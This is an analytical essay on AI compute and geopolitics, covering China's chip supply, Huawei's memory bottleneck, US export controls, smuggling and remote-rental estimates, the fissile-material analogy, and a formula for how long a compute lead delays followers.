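| Chips in China, smuggled ones included, plus chips rented abroad | Early 2026 | About 12.5% |
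| Performance of known AI supercomputers | April 2025 | 15% |

The 10 percent figure comes from customs records and appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the American share at 72 percent. The 12.5 percent figure comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use. The oldest figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which includes only the machines its researchers had found.

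Training a frontier model takes a great many chips in one place, so the size of a country's largest sites matters too. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in China has about 130,000 H100 equivalents. It estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, has about 123,000 (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*), and that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 (*Huawei Horinger*). The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million. Zhangbei has about 12 percent of that capacity, and Horinger about 7 percent.

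### From a design to a data centre

The number of suppliers and the time they need to expand vary widely between steps of the supply chain. The times below are rough.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | 2 to 4 years for a new design | About ten companies, with weaker chips |
| Logic dies | TSMC; Samsung and Intel are far behind | 3 to 4 years for a new factory | SMIC, with about half TSMC's transistor density |
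| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 to 3 years for a new factory | CXMT and XMC have begun production |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC, plus a few others | 1 to 2 years | Several companies with less experience |
| Building and electricity | Many builders, but three main makers of large gas turbines | 1 to 2 years for a building, often longer for power | Plenty of electricity |
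| Finance | A few very large companies, investors and governments | Months | Much lower spending |

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A chipmaker can't make one much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put two or more in a single chip. Even TSMC, the most experienced company, needs years to bring a new factory into production. It began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

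A fast logic die sits idle unless data reaches it quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Assembling these parts is called packaging, and if it fails, the maker loses good memory and logic dies together. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity faster than anyone could build a chip factory, roughly doubling it in 2024 and again in 2025.

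IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that when supply is short, each Nvidia H200 built for China uses memory, logic and packaging capacity that could have gone into a newer chip for an American customer. So in a shortage, a chip is rival in Romer's sense even before anyone buys it.

Electricity is the one step where China has the advantage. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, where many data centres wait years for a grid connection. China can also use more electricity to make up for weaker chips. Horinger's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for each chip in a server of real H100s. This substitution is workable if China has enough chips.

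Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if trends up to 2025 continue, the leading site of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. Few organisations could pay for that. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants the controls kept, reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks the Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get chips. That is probably part of the reason, but they also earn less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

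### Why memory limits Huawei

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Ascend chip is also far less powerful, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of the estimate.

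Huawei got most of the memory for these chips by avoiding HBM or by buying it abroad:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese-made |
| 910C | 430,000 | HBM from a foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR as a substitute to work around the HBM shortage. A model answers a user in two stages. It first reads the question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer word by word, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. Huawei built the 950PR for reading and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles writing.

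To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also calculates Huawei's output using Chinese-made HBM alone. It splits Nvidia's lead into two parts and multiplies them:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

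The memory gap narrows as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands its HBM capacity, which the research firm SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia moves to better chips over the same period, so it gets more computation from each gigabyte of memory. Huawei can't improve its chips as quickly because SMIC, which makes them, can't pack transistors as tightly without EUV machines. By 2028 Huawei would still make only about a million H100 equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

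The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. Measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, Nvidia's lead over the same Chinese-HBM output falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December McGuire assumed 800,000 for Huawei alone, a deliberately aggressive figure, and Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis think Huawei made about that many. Much of the unexpected output depended on foreign parts, though. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules, and a teardown of the 910C found Korean memory. Those supplies are running out. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, with Chinese HBM capacity at 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates only 12 to 18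 million H100 equivalents, at most 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

H100 equivalents also overstate the performance of Chinese chips, because they measure theoretical arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications are closer to the H100's than that figure suggests. DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Chinese developers trained over 90 percent of their notable language models up to 2024 on Western chips. Huawei's programming tools are much younger than Nvidia's, but they should improve as more Chinese companies have to use them.

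### American controls since 2022

The United States has changed its rules on AI chips about once every four months since October 2022, sometimes to tighten them and sometimes to loosen them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bans sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, judged by arithmetic speed and by the speed of links between chips. |
| October 2023 | It tightens the arithmetic limit, which also bans the chips Nvidia had made to fit the first rule. |
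| November 2023 | The licence requirement begins to cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. |
| December 2024 | It restricts sales of HBM to China. |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to many more countries. |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had made to fit the 2023 rule. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration decides not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. |
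| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, but China restricts imports of the chip. |
| December 2025 | It announces that it will allow sales of the much stronger H200. |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department reminds exporters that the 2023 rule on subsidiaries still applies. |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for data centres abroad that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. |

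Nvidia responded to each of the first two rules with chips that fell just within the limits. After the first, it sold the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. Chinese buyers got about 240,000 of them in a year. After the second, it sold the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had a lot of memory bandwidth, making it good for running models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million.

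Gaps between the announcement and enforcement of rules also gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. Before the rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, they had accumulated more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

The dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries shows that an export rule can exist without working. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended authorisation requirements to a broad set of additional countries. After the administration stopped enforcing it, Chinese companies may have obtained top Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, replied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that those sales had needed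 a licence since 17 November 2023.

The reversal on the H200 was the largest change. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20. He attributes the decision partly to a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, though his own figures contradict that idea.

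### Five ways around the shortage

Chinese companies have several ways to get compute, and most of the estimates are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimates and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling are in H100 equivalents and cover the period up to about the end of 2025:

| Route | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
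| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |

With ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggling, the total is 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A ChinaTalk colleague also got 2.8 million by working from the compute needed to train and run China's models. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he said his method involved more guesswork.

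Licensed imports are the easiest route to count, since the sellers are public companies, and they could also grow fastest. BIS approved licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If each chip were worth about one H100, that would be nearly twice the compute China had ever imported legally. But the licences, which date from December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

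Nvidia did later ship some licensed chips. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, then stopped, and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One method adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. The first gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000.

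The known allegations alone add up to almost 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent, and this assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty in its estimate. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially, as when the Supermicro news raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

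Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling, but the amount is uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. This is a tiny number of chips, but it shows that even public institutions could buy them.

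Smugglers can bring in memory too. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Renting chips abroad may have been China's largest source of computing power. Until November 2026 the rules mostly covered who could own or receive a chip, not who could use one over the internet, so Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or the United States. ChinaTalk thinks clusters in Southeast Asia provide most of the total. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell it how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. Distance should matter little for large-scale training, because the heavy communication takes place inside the data centre,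 though ChinaTalk doubts that distant machines are useful for it. China's own limits on sending user data abroad could be a bigger obstacle.

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as closing this route around the restrictions on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and covers data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effect. Enforcement will depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

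Stockpiles delay the effects of a ban but can't grow after it starts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM in 2026, and some of that memory is already in chips that the table counts as Chinese-made.

Domestic production is the only route that no foreign government can close directly, though restrictions on chipmaking machines slow it. Besides Huawei, ChinaTalk counts nine smaller Chinese chip designers that together supply roughly a fifth of the domestic total. China is also building bigger data centres for these chips. DeepSeek plans one of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, using Huawei chips, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*).

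### Is compute like fissile material?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments guard advanced AI chips much as they guard the material for nuclear bombs. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, governments would track high-end chips, license their sale and resale, and inspect the places that hold them. Chips could also check their own location and stop working if moved without permission. The main purpose is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

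Much supports their comparison. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and the methods for training a model are of little use without them. Chip supply is also more concentrated than uranium supply ever was. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and one makes most of the best logic dies. Groves failed to corner uranium ore, which turned out to be common.

Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory explained the spread of aircraft carriers, and Lauren Kahn disagreed in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and that a system designed to stop the spread of one weapon is a poor fit for it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero accepted some parallels with the atomic bomb but stressed that AI has much wider uses.

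| Property | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quantity | The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium as the amount for one bomb | Tens of chips to run a large open-weight model, perhaps 100,000 or more to train a frontier one |
| Reuse | A bomb uses up its material | A chip can work for years on any number of models |
| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, tiny for weapons-grade material | Almost all demand is civilian |
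| Detectability | Inspectors can weigh and sample it, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Large data centres are visible from space, but single chips are easy to hide |
| Obsolescence | None in a human lifetime | Severe within a few years |
| Copying the product | Nobody can copy a bomb without more material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model |

The difference in minimum quantity matters most for terrorists. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case could hold more than 2,000 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a leak of that size defeats any attempt to keep small groups from running a model. But the same chips amount to about 141,000 H100 equivalents, only 13 percent of Colossus 2, the largest American site, so a state that smuggled them all would still be far behind. This supports Toner's view that chip controls do more to limit who can train frontier models than to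 stop small groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put stopping small groups first. They also propose guarding model weights and adding safeguards, but those measures only help with models that nobody has published.

Chips are harder to police than uranium because the same chip can do civilian or military work and because civilian demand is large. A country that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium well beyond reactor grade, and inspectors can look for that step. A chip needs no physical change to switch from answering customers' questions to training a military model, so an inspector would have to know what software it was running. Governments also have commercial reasons to allow chip sales. Weapons-grade uranium has hardly any civilian market, whereas Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from licensed sales to China even under tight rules.

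The largest sites are easier to detect. American intelligence missed the Soviet centrifuge plants, but Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling-tower fans to tell which buildings at Horinger were running. The images don't show whose model the chips are training. The IAEA tries to account for uranium by the kilogram, while the 90 percent range for the number of smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

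Export controls on chips are more effective because chips become obsolete. Iran's highly enriched uranium will be as useful in fifty years as it is now, but a country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years even if it keeps every old one. China bought about 200,000 A100s before the October 2022 ban, and together they have less arithmetic speed than Horinger. The government that imposes the ban also has to keep revising it, because an old limit soon either allows too little for its own exporters to benefit or allows so much that it no longer restricts anyone.

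Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied, so Moonshot can give K3 to the whole world and still have it.

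## How long does a compute lead delay followers?

By a simple calculation, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind at current rates of progress. Testers have mostly measured lags of three to eight months between public models. Either followers get more out of their chips than the calculation assumes, or the measurements miss part of the lead, and there is evidence for both.

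### Falling costs help leaders too

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to explain why AI capabilities spread and why the leaders can stay ahead anyway. They write the performance p of a model as

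p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Every year, therefore, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"), and a given sum buys more performance (the "performance effect").

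Suppose the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls tenfold each year, and a company spends $100 million on the first model that can hack into a bank. A firm with $10 million can train an equally capable model a year later, and a person with $10,000 can do so after four years. But after the first year, the company can spend another $100 million on a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

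The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and everyone else has caught up. In a direct contest, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can stay valuable. General-purpose AI does not seem to be near a ceiling, since the best score on Epoch AI's broad index keeps rising by about 14 points a year.

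Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 three years later, and they have stopped publishing their methods. Both changes widen the gap between leaders and followers. Open-weight releases narrow it because followers can use those models without paying to train their own.

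The ImageNet cost fell about 3.8-fold a year, and most newer estimates show faster declines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Algorithms and training data have improved much faster than that, but nobody knows exactly how fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all software improvements, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

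Studies disagree partly because they count different stages of training. Older studies covered only the long first stage, while newer ones include some of the later stages, where reasoning models made large gains. The data are also thin, because most companies don't disclose how much compute they used. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an implausible 244-million-fold improvement in training efficiency per year.

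If software improves threefold a year and chips by 49 percent, the cost of a fixed capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. If software instead improves tenfold a year, the cost falls about 15-fold. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in about four and a half years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

### A formula for the lag

Effective compute means compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and it is a rough guide to how capable a model can be. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both laboratories' compute grows at rate c, algorithms improve at rate a, and new methods reach the follower d years after the leader has them. If the leader's effective compute today is 1, the follower's after t years is

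(1 / R) × e^(ct) × e^(a(t − d))

The follower reaches the leader's present level when this equals 1. Solving for t gives

lag = (ln R + a × d) / (c + a)

This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not a published result. The rates are natural logarithms, so fourfold growth a year is ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute, compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold, and methods take half a year to spread:

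lag = (2.30 + 1.10 × 0.5) / (1.39 + 1.10) = 1.15 years, or about 14 months

Half a year is a reasonable guess for d. DeepSeek published its reasoning model four months after OpenAI released the first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release.

The table keeps the tenfold gap and the half-year delay and varies the other two rates:

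| Growth in compute a year | Gain in efficiency a year | Lag in months | Months added if the compute gap doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 14 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 23 | 5.5 |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 11 | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 14 | 3.6 |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 13 | 2.6 |

Current estimates imply a delay of 11 months. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and its best guess for software progress is tenfold a year. The delay depends little on the software rate, the least certain input. Faster software progress helps the follower make up for having fewer chips, but it also means that a half-year delay in learning the methods leaves the follower further behind.

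Slower growth in compute makes the lag longer, because a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips needs more time to grow tenfold. A slowdown is likely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, and leading laboratories have outpaced that by taking a larger share, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would use about 80 percent of it within five years. Companies have also been lengthening their training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI expects these to reach the longest that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027.

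The formula also assumes that both laboratories' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's only 2.5-fold, the leader was at the follower's present level 11 months ago, but the follower will need 13 months to reach the leader's present level. This is one reason the lag is longer counted forward than backward. The compute gap would also double every year, and each doubling would add about two months to the backward lag.

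Algorithmic improvements may not help every laboratory equally, either. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If more improvements work like this, a laboratory with more chips gains more from the same idea, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

### Why the measured lags are shorter

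At current rates, the formula gives a lag of seven months for a threefold gap in compute. The real gap has been larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did better than its compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the operations that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. At tenfold progress a year, six months of software improvements would have made up only a factor of about three. The remaining factor of nearly four, or slightly less because K2.5 did not quite match GPT-5's score, must have come from other sources.

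Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most likely source of followers' extra efficiency. Epoch AI thinks distillation can give a follower several times as much capability for its compute, but calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time, to train smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 93 percent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97 percent, but only 49 percent on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71 percent. So distillation passes on some skills better than others, and a follower that tests only the skills that transfer well will look closer to the leader than it is. A laboratory that wants a reasoning model probably still has to run its own large-scale trial-and-error training.

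The table shows how far each explanation could shorten the 11-month lag:

| Change to the calculation | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Distillation triples the follower's effective compute | 7 |
| Distillation multiplies it by five | 6 |
| New methods reach the follower in three months instead of six | 9 |
| The compute gap is fourfold instead of tenfold | 8 |
| The leader releases models four months after training them, and the follower releases at once | 7 |

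Either distillation or delayed release alone could account for the typical measured lag. Together, assuming a threefold gain from distillation, they would shorten the lag to about three months, the shortest that testers commonly find. But delayed release partly limits distillation, because rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. When leaders keep their best models private for longer, they therefore increase the real lag while making the public lag look shorter.

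The compute gap may be smaller for some companies. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used a fifth to a quarter as much compute as GPT-5. Renting chips abroad also helps, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Chinese companies can easily do this. But renting does little to explain why a tenfold gap in spending leads to such a short lag, because companies pay for rented chips too.

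Patel gives more of the credit for Kimi K3 to Moonshot's small, talented team. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone." Scarcity may even have encouraged good work, since a shortage of chips led Moonshot to build its own software for getting more out of them. According to Tom's Hardware's report on K3's launch (2026), Moonshot says two design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, launched a year earlier. That is an achievement, but no more than the field's usual progress in a year.

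Followers can close the gap through better research only if they improve faster than leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that they do. Testing an idea takes compute, and many ideas that look good in small trials fail in large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Leaders can also read the papers that followers publish. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up the difference.

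### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for $5.6 million. A month later, after its R1 model became popular, many investors concluded that frontier AI no longer needed expensive chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, and got its figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At about $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips in total.

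So $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the access effect, the price of repeating a result once somebody has worked out the recipe, but not of the cost of working it out. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn from what the leaders have done.

V3 was still unusually cheap to train for its quality. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU hours on faster chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months before V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. The mistake was comparing the cost of one DeepSeek run with an American company's whole budget.

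### Running a model after it has spread

Followers who download a model avoid the delay of training one, but they still need chips to run it. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is stored in half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. That is almost the entire memory of a DGX B200, Nvidia's server with eight B200 chips, and leaves hardly any room for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips in one tightly linked system. At $30,000 a chip, that is nearly $2 million, which a university or a criminal syndicate could pay but a hobbyist couldn't.

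K3 is not especially cheap to use, either. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Moonshot charges five times as much for K3's input text as it did for K2's a year earlier.

The number of copies a country or company can run also matters. A leader with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same public model, and this advantage doesn't shrink as the model gets older. One copy that finds a software flaw in a day is useful to an attacker, but checking all the software a government uses takes thousands of copies. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz mention that large investors can use their ability to run more and faster copies for defence.

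Demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's AI chips can process grows three- or fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. AI chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough to meet demand.

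Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, thinks Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. He also thinks the Chinese government doesn't take the risks of AI seriously, and considers this reason three times as important. If he is right about the chips, American export controls have helped spread the models that American companies compete with. Ball has an interest in this argument, since OpenAI sells access to closed models.

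### Does AI-run research make a lead grow?

A compute lead might grow if AI can do AI research, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers, find better algorithms, and use those algorithms to build stronger AI researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the most detailed published evidence that this has begun. It reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns in a year. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices, but a laboratory short of chips would still struggle to match this use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*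 finds that the spending has recently doubled about every month.

These figures measure activity, and OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had far more compute than the year before, so the agents may not explain the increase. People still choose which ideas to pursue, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

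Economists study this question by estimating how much efficiency improves when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, AI systems doing research could speed up their own improvement without any new chips, but if it less than doubles, the speed-up dies out. Estimates fall on both sides of a doubling. Epoch AI thinks most of them overstate how much research alone can achieve, because much of the past improvement came from using a few good ideas, such as the transformer, at ever larger scale, which requires more chips as well as more researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises another limit: millions of AI researchers may have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

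A shortage of chips would slow the whole field, but it would also make the leader's advantage in chips more valuable. If good ideas were plentiful and experiments scarce, a laboratory that could run ten times as many experiments would learn much faster. OpenAI says compute limits its research and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear.

What followers can learn matters as much as how fast the leader improves. If software progress sped up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year and followers still learned each method half a year later, the formula's lag would fall from 11 months to 9, but the gap in effective compute would grow from about 32-fold to 100-fold. The gap would grow because the leader would gain more in the half-year before followers learned each method. If followers never learned the methods, they would fall further behind every year.

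Measured lags do not yet clearly show a growing lead. Most were between three and eight months in 2025 and 2026, and UK AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shortened. The use of AI in research rose steeply over the same period. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Leaders also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an early acceleration would be hard to see from outside.

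### What a delay of a few months is worth

At current rates, halving a rival's compute adds about two months to the rival's lag, and cutting it to a tenth adds seven months. Keeping the leader's methods secret for another six months adds about three and a half months. These delays are small if the aim is to deny a rival a capability permanently, but they may matter if somebody uses the extra time.

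Toner lists ways to prepare during an adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Power and water utilities could fix their software and practise recovering from an attack. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve their monitoring of disease outbreaks, and require DNA synthesis firms to screen orders. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay open-weight versions of the newest capabilities and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has them.

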